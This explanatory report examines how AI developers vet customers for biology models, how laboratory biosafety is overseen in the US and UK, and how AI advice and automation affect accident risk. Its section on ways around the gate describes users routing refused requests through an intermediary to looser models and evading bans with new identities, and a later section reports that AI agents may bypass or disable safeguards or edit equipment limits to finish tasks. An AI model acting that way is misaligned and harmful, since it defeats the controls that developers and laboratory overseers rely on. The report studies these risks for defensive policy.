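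OpenAI and Anthropic take different risks. OpenAI trained a model to answer difficult biology questions and must keep it from people who might misuse it. Anthropic can loosen safeguards for only some customers, but it then needs to know which ones to trust. Its page on Mythos 5.2 covers prices and data retention but doesn't list the criteria for vetting life scientists. OpenAI has published more about its criteria, although that doesn't show that it vets more strictly.

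Governments can also restrict access to a model, even for customers who pass the developer's own checks. Anthropic told customers that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had become unavailable. It later told them that export controls had ended and that it had restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

### Who may be shut out

Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at established institutions. A researcher at a large university has an institutional email address, a publication record and colleagues who can vouch for her. Someone at a new company or a poorly funded laboratory may have none of these, even if her work is just as legitimate. Carter and Butchello found this concern among DNA suppliers and the experts they interviewed, particularly about researchers in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated check, to judge the evidence.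 Another worried that scientists might withhold identifying details for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Some of OpenAI's security terms would also be hard for a very small laboratory to meet. The form for its mainline models includes statements that the customer has a lead for insider threats and uses controls such as reviewing access periodically and separating the duties of staff with special privileges, which a company of three people could do only to a limited extent. Applicants tick the statements that apply to them, so a missing control may not rule a laboratory out, but a reviewer could reasonably prefer a customer that has all of them.

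Developers can offset some of this. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted teams that build defences against biological threats. Qualified teams anywhere in the world can apply, including academic and non-profit ones. This could help a small group with a suitable project, but not a group that studies an ordinary crop disease. Hosted access can also spare poorer laboratories the cost of computers and technical staff, if the developer lets them in.

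Shutting out small laboratories may leave a developer with safer customers on average, even if the vetting does not cover safety. Established institutions are probably more likely to have a biosafety officer and a committee. But this would be a rough way to select for safety, because it would also exclude careful small laboratories and admit careless large ones. It would not make any laboratory safer either, since those that failed the vetting would carry on with the same equipment and get advice elsewhere.

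### Ways around the gate

Managed access works only while the developer controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's code, training data and weights (the parameters it learned in training), anyone can use the model without being vetted and can fine-tune it (train it further) for their own purposes. Carter and Butchello expect some version of such a model to remain available indefinitely.

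A partial release can have much the same result, because someone with the code and training data but not the weights can train an equivalent model if they have enough computing power. Withholding the weights therefore protects the model only while training remains too expensive for the people the developer is worried about. For this reason, Carter and Butchello would allow full and open release only at the lowest risk level. However, most of the potentially dangerous biology tools in the assessment that Chan and colleagues cite were already fully open source.

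Open-weight models also limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can achieve by vetting customers. If an open-weight model took a year to match GPT-Rosalind at a particular task, vetting would delay unapproved users by a year at most. That delay can be valuable if other people use the time to improve DNA screening or prepare vaccines. The length of the delay depends on the task, and a general ranking of AI models is a poor guide to it. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is ahead of GPT-5.5 on unpublished protocols but behind it on virology, so an open-weight model could also catch up in one area of biology long before another.

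People can also get round controls on models that remain closed. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that the users in the chikungunya case reached Claude through an intermediary platform that hid their location. When Claude rejected a request, the platform passed it to other AI models with looser safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator came back with new identities. This happened on Anthropic's ordinary service, and new identities should be harder to pass off in its vetted programme.

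The same case shows why checking that someone is a real scientist isn't enough. The grant application described the researchers as civilians, but the work had links to a military research institute. A vetting team that confirmed only their names and qualifications could have missed this. It would also have needed to check who was paying for the research and who would carry it out.

### What a developer checks and what it takes on trust

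A developer can verify that a customer meets a condition by checking the facts itself or relying on someone else to check them. It can also accept an attestation, which is a signed statement the customer makes about itself. Application reviews can mix the two, because a reviewer may check only part of an applicant's account before judging how convincing it is.

OpenAI's published conditions for biology customers can be sorted in this way, and also by whether they concern security or laboratory safety. Most apply to GPT-Rosalind, and the table marks those that come from the form for mainline models. The table also draws on OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page about giving fuller answers to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

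| Condition | What it protects | How OpenAI handles it |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation is authentic and passes compliance screening | Security | Verifies it, for non-government applicants |
| The applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply (mainline form) | Security | Requires details that it can verify |
| A legitimate mission and a credible use | Security | Reviews the application |
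| Research governance and safety oversight | Security, and possibly laboratory safety | Reviews it, but gives no detailed standard in the system card |
| Controls on insider risk, misconduct reporting and a named lead (mainline form) | Security | Accepts the customer's attestation |
| Access only for approved users, and removal of those who no longer need it | Security | Makes the customer responsible and seeks to monitor failures |
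| Notice within 24 hours of unauthorised access or misuse (mainline form) | Security | Relies on the customer to report it |
| Biosafety controls (special access programme) | Laboratory safety | Considers them, but does not name any on the help page |
| Containment, staff training and committee approval | Laboratory safety | Does not name them in the GPT-Rosalind system card |

Nearly all the conditions OpenAI spells out are about security. On the help page, OpenAI says it weighs "biosafety and security controls" before granting special access, which could include asking about containment. But the page refers to the system card for ChatGPT agent, a model from July 2025, so it probably describes an arrangement older than GPT-Rosalind. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, it listed "strong governance and safety oversight" among its principles for granting access, and explained that organisations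 must maintain suitable governance, compliance and misuse-prevention controls. "Compliance" could include laboratory rules, but the only kind of harm OpenAI named there was misuse.

The form for mainline models also lists "biosafety" among the approved uses, where it describes a subject that customers may study with the model. A company without a laboratory could qualify by writing software for biosafety officers.

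OpenAI's published material describes its expectations about insiders and passwords in much more detail than any expectations about biosafety cabinets and technicians. OpenAI may still ask applicants about laboratory safety. It can request further documents before approval and throughout the access period, so a reviewer worried about a virology project could ask which biosafety level it used and whether a committee had approved it. Applicants may also volunteer this information.

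Attestations have some force even when nobody checks them. Under the form for mainline models, false information is a material breach of contract, and customers who break the terms may have to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim. A contract is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack, but a false statement gives the company a simple reason to close the account. For accidents, honest error is a bigger problem than lying. A laboratory head may sincerely attest that a safety cabinet works when its filter has failed, and a penalty for lying won't reveal the fault.

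The duty to report problems within 24 hours also has little to do with accidents. Customers must tell OpenAI about unauthorised access, misuse or compromise of their access, and breaches of the terms. A stolen password would count, but an infection that a technician caught while following the model's advice in an approved project normally would not. Customers must also report changes to what they wrote in their application, so a broken exhaust fan would count only if the application had described the ventilation.

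### One approval, many laboratories

A university may have hundreds of laboratories, and checking that the university is genuine reveals almost nothing about any one of them. The researcher who died of plague in Chicago in 2009 worked at a university that would probably have passed every check of identity and mission described here.

Suppose, as before, that five in 100 laboratories have a faulty safety cabinet, and that vetting admits only institutions where two in 100 do. The developer's customers would be safer on average, but the developer still wouldn't know which laboratories had the faulty cabinets, and it would give every laboratory the same answers.

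Developers know even less about each laboratory when they let customers decide who gets access. OpenAI leaves it to the customer to decide which employees have a legitimate need for GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic also delegates this decision in its discounted plan for academic and non-profit scientists, which is separate from its verification programme and does not unlock Fable's blocked biology. Once Anthropic has verified a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a research group), that person can add other lab members, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. This is a sensible way to handle accounts, since the head of a laboratory knows who works there. But a new member could be a student who started last week and has never handled a live virus, and the developer would have no reason to find out.

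By checking project plans, a developer would learn more about the work, because the plans might name the virus and the experiments. But they would describe what the laboratory intends to do, not what its staff do in practice. A biosafety officer's signature, which DNA suppliers often request, would be better evidence because the officer works inside the institution and can inspect the biosafety cabinet.

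## What laboratory safety consists of and who enforces it

A biosafety officer can open a virologist's safety cabinet, test its airflow and tell her to stop using it, none of which an AI developer can do. But several other parts of laboratory safety leave records that an outsider could ask to see.

A draft policy from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, names who is responsible for each part of laboratory safety. The policy (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026) is not yet in force, but it is a useful guide to who does what in a laboratory.

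### From risk assessment to incident reports

Under the draft, the lead scientist assesses the risk first, and the institution's biosafety committee then makes its own assessment. Both start from the agent's risk group, one of four numbered from least to most dangerous. Work involving needles, aerosols or large culture volumes can require stricter containment for the same virus. For a new kind of organism with no recommended containment level, the committee would have to ask NIH to set one. NIH's examples include organisms made by synthetic biology with the help of AI. An AI developer might learn of a plan to make such an organism before the committee did, because it has the user's conversation with the model, but only the institution and NIH could hold up the work.

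The lead scientist also chooses the containment equipment and has to keep it working. A biosafety officer inspects it periodically, although NIH requires such an officer only for work at BSL-3 or BSL-4 and for gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a population). For other work, another official could do the inspections. An AI developer cannot find a leaking cabinet, because that takes someone in the room with the right instrument, but the lab could easily email the developer the certificate from the cabinet's last test.

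Training leaves a record too, but daily practice leaves almost none, and usually only the lead scientist and colleagues in the same room can see it. NIH would make the lead scientist responsible for watching how staff work and correcting their mistakes. Checking qualifications is a poor substitute for watching people work. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents in which people became infected or ill, most of them highly educated and with years of experience working with pathogens. Nine incidents are too few to show that experience doesn't help, especially since experienced people may do more of the risky work. Still, a developer that checked the degrees and publications of the people in these incidents would have had no reason to turn most of them away.

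NIH wants each biosafety committee to have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and to judge the facilities, the procedures and the staff's training before it approves a project. Approvals would last up to three years. A single member could approve some lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, such as research on unmodified agents in risk group 2. Committee members know far more about a project than an AI developer does, but much of what they know comes from the scientist's application.

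Inspectors can check whether the application was true. The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run together, regulates work with a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola virus. Its annual report for 2024 lists 230 registered organisations and 196 inspections, or about one per organisation. Some inspections are unannounced. Virginia Tech's *Monthly Report October 2024* (2024) records one by CDC at a BSL-3 laboratory, and the university's own staff inspected four BSL-2 laboratories that month. Inspectors can test equipment, read records and question staff, but they see only a day or a few days of work.

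Incident reporting depends on a worker noticing that something went wrong and admitting it. Anyone who releases a listed agent, whether or not they are registered, must tell the Federal Select Agent Program immediately. Under the draft, NIH would require notice within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days for incidents that pose a significant risk to health. Institutions would also have to publish their incident reports, including those too minor to send to NIH, which could make staff less willing to report mistakes. The draft partly addresses this with a separate national centre where institutions could report near misses in confidence. NIH could not use those reports for enforcement unless the incident had led to an infection or a release into the environment.

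### What the accident records show

A 2024 scoping review by Blacksell and colleagues in *The Lancet Microbe* gathered existing reports of laboratory-acquired infections and escapes of pathogens from laboratories. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, the review found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Eight of the incidents were fatal. Staff had made procedural errors in 69.3% of the 309 incidents.

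High containment does not rule out such errors. The same source describes six documented escapes of the SARS virus in the early 2000s, one from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan and four from a single BSL-3 laboratory in China.

The mandatory reports made to the Federal Select Agent Program mostly concern exposures that made nobody ill. In 2024, the year of the newest annual report listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, the programme received 273 reports of releases, in which a worker was exposed to an agent or the agent got past the primary containment barriers. It judged that 231 of these involved exposure at work. Employers gave medical checks, monitoring or treatment to 945 people, none of whom fell ill. The programme also received nine reports of losses, eight of which were due to record-keeping errors, and no reports of theft.

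Of the 273 reports, 83 came from registered laboratories. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories, which also accounted for 876 of the 945 people. A technician there may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn days later that it contained a listed bacterium. The virologist, by contrast, knows what she is growing. The total therefore reflects the hazards of diagnosis more than those of research for which a scientist would consult an AI model.

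The 2024 report gives examples of causes but does not count them. An older count is available from Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*. Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, obtained the programme's reports to Congress under freedom of information law. In one of them, from around 2020, the listed causes add up to 193:

| Cause of release | Number | Share |
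|---|---|---|
| Handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar protection | 138 | 72% |
| Failure of personal protective equipment | 22 | 11% |
| Needlestick or similar exposure | 10 | 5% |
| Equipment or mechanical failure | 9 | 5% |
| Spill | 9 | 5% |
| Escaped animal | 4 | 2% |
| Bite or scratch from an infected animal | 1 | 1% |

Both sources suggest that most recorded incidents begin with how people handle material, and that relatively few begin with a machine breaking down. They do not establish that human error causes about 70% of accidents, because their figures measure different things. Blacksell and colleagues counted infections and escapes, while most of the releases reported to Congress harmed nobody. Handling an agent outside a cabinet is also not always a mistake. The technician with the patient's sample may have followed the normal procedure for a sample that looked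 harmless.

Under-reporting limits both sources. An infection enters the scientific literature only if someone recognises it, traces it to the laboratory and writes it up. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that earlier lists are incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting. Reporting to the Federal Select Agent Program is compulsory, which helps, but incidents that nobody notices still go unreported.

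Records of laboratory-acquired infections may misrepresent their causes as well as their number. A worker remembers a needlestick, but a slow leak from a worn seal could infect someone without anyone suspecting the equipment. According to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, the cause often remains unknown or uncertain. Equipment failures could therefore be more common than recorded.

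Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 release reports to CDC from 2004 to 2010, 11 of which concerned infections. The 273 reports in 2024 could mean that releases have become more common, that laboratories report more of them, or both.

The programme also reports that, since it began in 2003, no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with listed agents. The record is good, but it covers only the agents and strains on the list. It leaves out the Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009, because the rules excluded the weakened strain he worked with.

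### Who is covered in the United States

Several sets of rules govern American laboratories, and which ones apply depends on who pays for the work, which agent it involves and whether the people doing it are employees. NIH (2026) presents its current guidelines alongside the draft that would replace them.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What the authorities can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
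| Current NIH Guidelines | NIH-supported institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Restrict or end funding | Natural pathogens, and institutions without NIH support |
| Select agent regulations | Anyone who holds, uses or transfers a listed agent, whoever pays | Inspect, suspend or revoke registration, and refer cases for fines or criminal investigation | Agents and weakened strains outside the list |
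| Workplace safety law | Most private employers | Inspect and fine | No general federal standard for infectious agents in laboratories |
| Federal policy on high-risk research (July 2026) | Institutions that receive federal life-science funding | End funding and bar an institution from more for up to five years | Institutions with no federal funding |

Oversight of natural pathogens has a large gap. If a virologist's virus is unmodified and not on the select agent list, the current NIH Guidelines do not require a committee to review her experiment, even if NIH funds it. Her university may still choose to require a review.

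The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace law. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and a specific standard covers pathogens carried in blood, but neither sets up a system for reviewing microbiology experiments. Federal OSHA also has no authority over employees of state universities, although many states, including Virginia, run approved schemes that cover them. Virginia Tech's reports for October 2024 and January 2025 mention the state inspectorate in connection with drinking water and a sheet-metal shop, while CDC inspects the BSL-3 laboratory. These reports cover only two months at one university, but they illustrate the difference between a general workplace inspector and a specialist.

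When an agent is removed from a regulatory list, the same work with it can fall outside specialist oversight. In 2024 the three agents that organisations most often registered with CDC were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a feverish illness people usually catch from animals. Virginia Tech's *Monthly Report January 2025* (2025) notes that *Brucella* had come off the select agent list and that the university had removed it from its registration. Virginia Tech's *Monthly Report April 2025* (2025) records a release of *Brucella abortus* in a BSL-3 laboratory and marks it as not reportable to either NIH or the Federal Select Agent Program. The same report includes a pipette puncture involving a modified adeno-associated virus, which did require an immediate report to NIH because the modification brought the virus within NIH's rules. The *Brucella* strain was presumably unmodified and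 so outside those rules.

Even under the select agent rules, the authorities rarely use their strongest powers. In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations. One organisation entered a voluntary plan to correct its failings, and the programme referred another for possible fines. These low numbers could mean that registered laboratories mostly obey the rules, which is how the programme interprets them, or that the programme prefers persuasion.

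The number and speed of inspections can also change. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 197 final inspection reports in 2024, all within its target of 30 business days. In 2025, a year when funding lapsed at both of its parent departments, it issued 164, 88% of them on time (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

### Two American reforms, neither yet in full effect

An executive order of May 2025 led to a federal policy on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. Scientists seeking federal money must state in writing whether their project might meet this definition, and an independent federal body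 will review uncertain cases. The policy also restricts funding for research abroad.

Under the policy, agencies have until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review groups. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists fear the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

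The policy has limited reach over privately funded work. An institution that takes federal life-science money must report dangerous gain-of-function research that other funders support. One that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop such research nationwide. Purely computational work is mostly exempt. The policy doesn't apply to designing a more dangerous virus with software unless a proposal includes plans to make the virus.

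The July policy mainly governs which experiments may go ahead. NIH's draft deals more with how safely people carry them out, and it would close some of the gaps described above. It would cover natural agents that cause human disease as well as modified ones, so the virologist's experiment would need approval. Any incident at BSL-3, including one like the *Brucella* release, would have to be reported to NIH. The draft would also loosen some rules. A single committee member could approve lower-risk projects, committees could lower the containment for agents in risk group 2 without asking NIH, and modified plants would no longer be covered.

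NIH is taking comments on the draft until 19 October 2026. The final version would take effect six months after publication, so it could not bind anyone before about April 2027. It would cover all biomedical research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, even projects that someone else pays for, but it would not bind institutions without NIH money.

### The United Kingdom

British law regulates laboratories as workplaces, so its requirements depend much less on who funds the research. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to protect its workers, and anyone else its work might harm, so far as is reasonably practicable. A start-up funded by investors has the same general duty as a university.

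Regulations made under the Act require employers to assess the risks of work with biological agents. Employers must also notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, before they first use agents from the three most dangerous of the four hazard groups. Separate regulations on genetic modification require laboratories to notify HSE of their premises and to get its consent for the riskiest work. HSE inspectors can enter laboratories and, if they find a risk of serious injury, order the work to stop at once, whereas NIH's main sanction is to withdraw funding.

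The British system also has limits. People can disagree about how much protection is "reasonably practicable", and HSE depends on employers to notify it honestly and report incidents. The general duties apply to work, so they are poorly suited to a hobbyist at home, although the rules on genetic modification can cover some people who are not at work.

### Laboratories without a specialist overseer

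A private company in the United States that takes no federal money could modify a virus that is not on the select agent list without any specialist federal body reviewing its biosafety. OSHA could inspect it as an employer, and state or local rules might apply. Otherwise its safety would depend on its own managers, and perhaps on an insurer or investor who asked questions. A community laboratory run by volunteers, or a person working in a garage, may not count as a workplace. GovAI calls such companies, laboratories and individuals grey zone actors.

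A laboratory without NIH funding can still be subject to federal oversight. *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, from the Association of Public Health Laboratories, quotes the director of Nebraska's laboratory, who points out that most public health laboratories do no NIH-sponsored research but answer to the Federal Select Agent Program for the dangerous agents they handle.

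The number of laboratories outside specialist oversight is hard to estimate. The United States had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, and in 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had approved 181 organisations to work at that level. Subtracting one figure from the other would not show how many laboratories the program leaves out, because the figures are 16 years apart and one organisation can have many laboratories. Many laboratories outside the program may still come under NIH's rules. Neither figure includes BSL-2 laboratories, where a good deal of ordinary work with human pathogens takes place.

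### What developers cannot do and what they do not ask

An AI developer has no legal right to enter a laboratory, test its equipment, order its staff to change how they work or make them report an accident. It also cannot supervise a technician through a chat window. No matter how strict its terms of access are, it would need someone on site to do these things.

Other parts of laboratory safety produce documents. Besides a project's biosafety level and committee approval, a developer could ask a customer for the date of the cabinet's last test, the staff's training records and the findings of the latest inspection. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names any of these in its published conditions.

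According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), institutions under the NIH Guidelines must now post the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held since June 2025. A developer vetting an American university could search those minutes for the project the customer had described, and would have little need to ask the university about it. If NIH adopts its draft, the university's incident reports will also be public.

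Paperwork would help least with daily practice, where most recorded accidents seem to begin, because a committee's approval cannot show whether technicians use the safety cabinet. Paperwork would be more useful for identifying a laboratory that has no committee, safety officer or record of inspection. At present, such a laboratory could meet every condition that OpenAI spells out in detail.

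## How AI developers already affect accident risk

An AI developer's model can make accidents in a virology laboratory more or less likely. Its advice to a virologist may include or omit a reminder to use the safety cabinet. The model may also help a beginner start work that he would otherwise have given up on, and it may direct the machines in an automated laboratory. A refusal may stop a dangerous experiment, but it may also withhold advice that would have made the experiment safer.

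Researchers have measured some early steps in these effects, such as whether a model can spot a hazard in a written scenario. The link from those steps to actual infections and releases rests mostly on argument.

### Safety advice

If the model advises the virologist to grow ten times as much virus, a good answer would also say that her biosafety committee may need to reassess the containment. An answer without that warning might fix her culture just as well, so she would have no reason to notice the omission.

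*LabSafety Bench* (2024) measures how well models recognise laboratory hazards. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 3,128 open-ended tasks based on written scenarios. In some of these tasks the model must identify the hazards in a scenario, and in others it must predict the consequences of an action.

In one scenario, a technician mixes chemicals that give off toxic gases. The sash (the sliding front window) of the fume hood is at 18 inches, and cardboard boxes are stacked nearby. In this example, an AI model correctly identifies the blocked escape route as a main hazard, along with a chemical spill, but misses the toxic gas. A technician who relied on that answer might move the boxes and keep breathing the fumes.

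The best scores were 86.55% on the text-only multiple-choice questions and 85.85% on predicting consequences, but only 67.85% on identifying hazards. This gap isn't surprising, since picking the right answer from a list is easier than coming up with it. The virologist's case is harder still, because she asks about her cells and the model would have to raise the subject of hazards itself. The scores may overstate how often it would do so. But the tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

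*LabSafety Bench* includes written biology questions about work at BSL-1 to BSL-3. It measures how a model answers them, but not whether scientists follow the answers or whether fewer people get infected as a result.

A low score doesn't show that AI models make laboratories less safe, either, because that depends on what the virologist would have done without one. A model's advice may well be worse than that of an experienced colleague who knows the laboratory. But if she would have asked nobody, even an incomplete list of hazards could help her, unless she assumes the list is complete.

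Developers directly control this part of accident risk because they decide what to train and test their models on. A troubleshooting test like the one OpenAI reported for GPT-Rosalind measures whether the model can fix an experiment. A developer that used only such tests could improve its model's protocols without noticing that they lacked safety warnings.

### Who attempts the work

AI models could also change who does laboratory work. In the computer-based study where AI help made novices 4.16 times as accurate, those novices outscored trained experts on several tests, according to Scale Labs, which helped to run it. If the same happened in the laboratory, people could start working with biological agents without the years of practice that usually come first.

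*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that tested this, which Chan and colleagues summarise. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions in a BSL-2 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. They had a goal for each task, a full set of equipment and a list of materials that included some they didn't need.

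The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The success rates for the individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | With AI models and internet | With internet only |
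|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI models and five without them completed all three core tasks, so chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI access ranges from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result applies to models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill at using them have improved since.

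The share of people who succeed in making a virus matters much less for accident risk than for misuse risk. An attacker who can't make the virus has no weapon, but people can infect themselves on the first day of an experiment they never complete. Accident risk therefore depends on how many people handle dangerous material and how often they do it.

The trial is less reassuring on that measure. Participants with AI models were more likely to start tasks, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. More people with AI models also succeeded at cell culture, which participants had to do before they could try to produce virus. AI help could therefore increase the number of people who work with live material without changing the number of finished viruses.

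AI help may also reduce the number of attempts each person needs. Among participants in Hong and colleagues' trial who succeeded at cell culture, the median was three attempts with AI models and four without. Suppose that each attempt carries the same small chance of an accident. If 100 people each made three attempts instead of four, total attempts would fall from 400 to 300, and expected accidents would fall by a quarter. But if AI help also attracted newcomers, that reduction would disappear once about 133 people were doing the work, because they would make about 400 attempts between them. Hong and colleagues recruited the participants and paid them by the hour, so the trial cannot show how many people AI would attract.

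Some people may start lab work because they expect more help from AI than they will get. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with the models became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This makes sense because skills such as keeping a culture sterile are easier to copy from a video than from text. The same is probably true of many safety skills, such as working in a cabinet without disturbing its airflow.

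#### What the trial leaves out about safety

Hong and colleagues report whether participants succeeded at their tasks, but they do not report safety errors, exposures or injuries. The participants also worked in unusually safe conditions. They had to complete BSL-2 safety training before they started. Their human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and their bacteria and virus do not cause disease. Active Site adds that trained safety officers watched them throughout. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the trial can't show how safely a beginner would work alone with something dangerous.

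The trial provides some evidence about bad advice. The AI models frequently gave participants wrong DNA sequences and wrong reagents. Participants had a good chance of discovering these mistakes because they could have their finished DNA sequenced within a day. A missing safety precaution is harder to discover. If working outside the cabinet infects someone once in every 1,000 times, people will see nothing go wrong the other 999 times and may conclude that the cabinet is unnecessary.

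In reflections on the trial published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors asks how researchers can find a model's wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversations (METR, 2026). It would be even harder to find the warnings that a model should have given but didn't.

A repeat of the trial could fill part of this gap. Safety officers already watch the participants, so they could also count errors such as handling cultures outside the cabinet, and researchers could compare the error rates of the two groups. A trial of this size could not detect a change in rare infections, but procedural errors should be common enough to count. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and most of the costs are fixed, so adding this measure might cost fairly little.

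Even then, a trial with novices would leave out people like the virologist. Most of the people in the Canadian records of laboratory infections were highly educated and had years of experience. AI advice might affect them quite differently from novices, because they can recognise a bad answer but may also be working with a real pathogen. METR urges researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though its concern is misuse rather than accidents, and it acknowledges that expert teams are harder to recruit.

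Researchers have forecast the wider consequences but not measured them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an informed judgement, and "human-caused" covers both accidents and attacks. A fivefold effect would also be well outside the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for 2025 models.

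### AI models that run the equipment

A person carrying out an experiment can ignore bad advice from a model, but automation can remove that check. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum says that AI agents (models that can plan and use outside tools with little supervision) may soon coordinate whole series of biological tools. It adds that automated laboratories open to outside customers, such as cloud laboratories, would make this easier.

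The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could protect higher-risk work by restricting access, requiring extra authorisation, keeping logs and having a person review what an AI agent plans to do. It proposes these measures against misuse, but some of them would also catch honest mistakes. If an agent told a pump to deliver 50 millilitres of virus culture instead of five, a reviewer could stop the instruction without working out what anyone intended. But the laboratory would have to tell the reviewer that five was the right amount.

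Developers can also see more when an agent directs laboratory work than they can in a chat. The agent's instructions to software and machines pass through the developer's service, so the developer could notice a sharp increase in a planned volume or a skipped decontamination step. But the developer wouldn't see a cracked tube or a worn seal unless the laboratory had a sensor there and shared the readings.

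The people who built BioMARS, the robotic system for cell culture, set its physical limits when they chose the robots and decided what each one could do. Instructions cannot override those limits. For example, a robot arm cannot reach further than its joints allow. A company that supplied only the AI model could block an instruction, but it would not control the physical limits.

Physical limits on laboratory equipment are more reliable than limits an AI agent can edit. The Frontier Model Forum cites experimental work suggesting that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside biological software tools. Those safeguards were meant to prevent misuse, but a similar problem could arise with equipment limits meant to prevent accidents. If a pump's maximum volume is set in a file that the agent can edit, the agent may change it to finish its task. A pump with a small reservoir would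 enforce the limit whatever the agent did.

Stopping an automated experiment can also be dangerous. If a safety classifier blocks a request halfway through a run, a robot could leave an open plate of live virus on its deck. This case is hypothetical, but business customers of Claude get a refusal by default, so a laboratory that used Claude to run its robots would have to build a routine for closing the plates, stopping the pumps and calling someone. The developer could help by documenting exactly what its service does when it blocks a request.

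There is also a good argument that automation will make accidents rarer. Most releases in the older federal count came from handling agents outside a safety cabinet or similar protection, and a robot in a sealed enclosure could do some of that handling. But people would still have to load samples, clear jams and remove waste, and a robot can repeat one bad instruction across hundreds of samples before anybody notices. A count of successful experiments won't show whether automated laboratories are safer, because that will depend on details like these.

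#### Developers that run or fund laboratories

A developer that opened its own wet laboratory would have much more control than one that only supplied a model. It could choose the biological agents, appoint a biosafety officer and stop unsafe work immediately. It would also take on an employer's duty to protect its workers and be directly responsible for its accidents.

Developers already play a smaller role by funding and advising laboratory research. The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders of the novice trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Staff from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run it. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. An institutional biosafety committee approved the work.

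The AI models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants' safety depended almost entirely on the laboratory's own precautions. Those precautions probably protected them from accidents better than any conversation filter would have.

### What refusals prevent and what they withhold

A refusal prevents an accident if it stops the experiment in which the accident would have happened. For example, Anthropic blocked requests for help with making chikungunya virus more transmissible. If the scientists who asked abandoned the experiments as a result, nobody could catch the altered virus from those experiments. Safeguards against misuse could therefore also prevent accidents, even if the developer knows nothing about the laboratory's containment.

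How much a refusal helps depends on what people do next. In the chikungunya case, the users' platform sent rejected requests to other AI models. This does not show whether any experiment went ahead, or whether switching models made one more dangerous.

Turning to a weaker model could raise or lower accident risk. Suppose the best model available to the virologist refuses her question, so she asks one that knows less. She handles less virus if its advice is so poor that she gives up. But if the advice is just good enough to keep her trying, she may handle more virus than she would have with a single good answer, and she may get worse safety advice.

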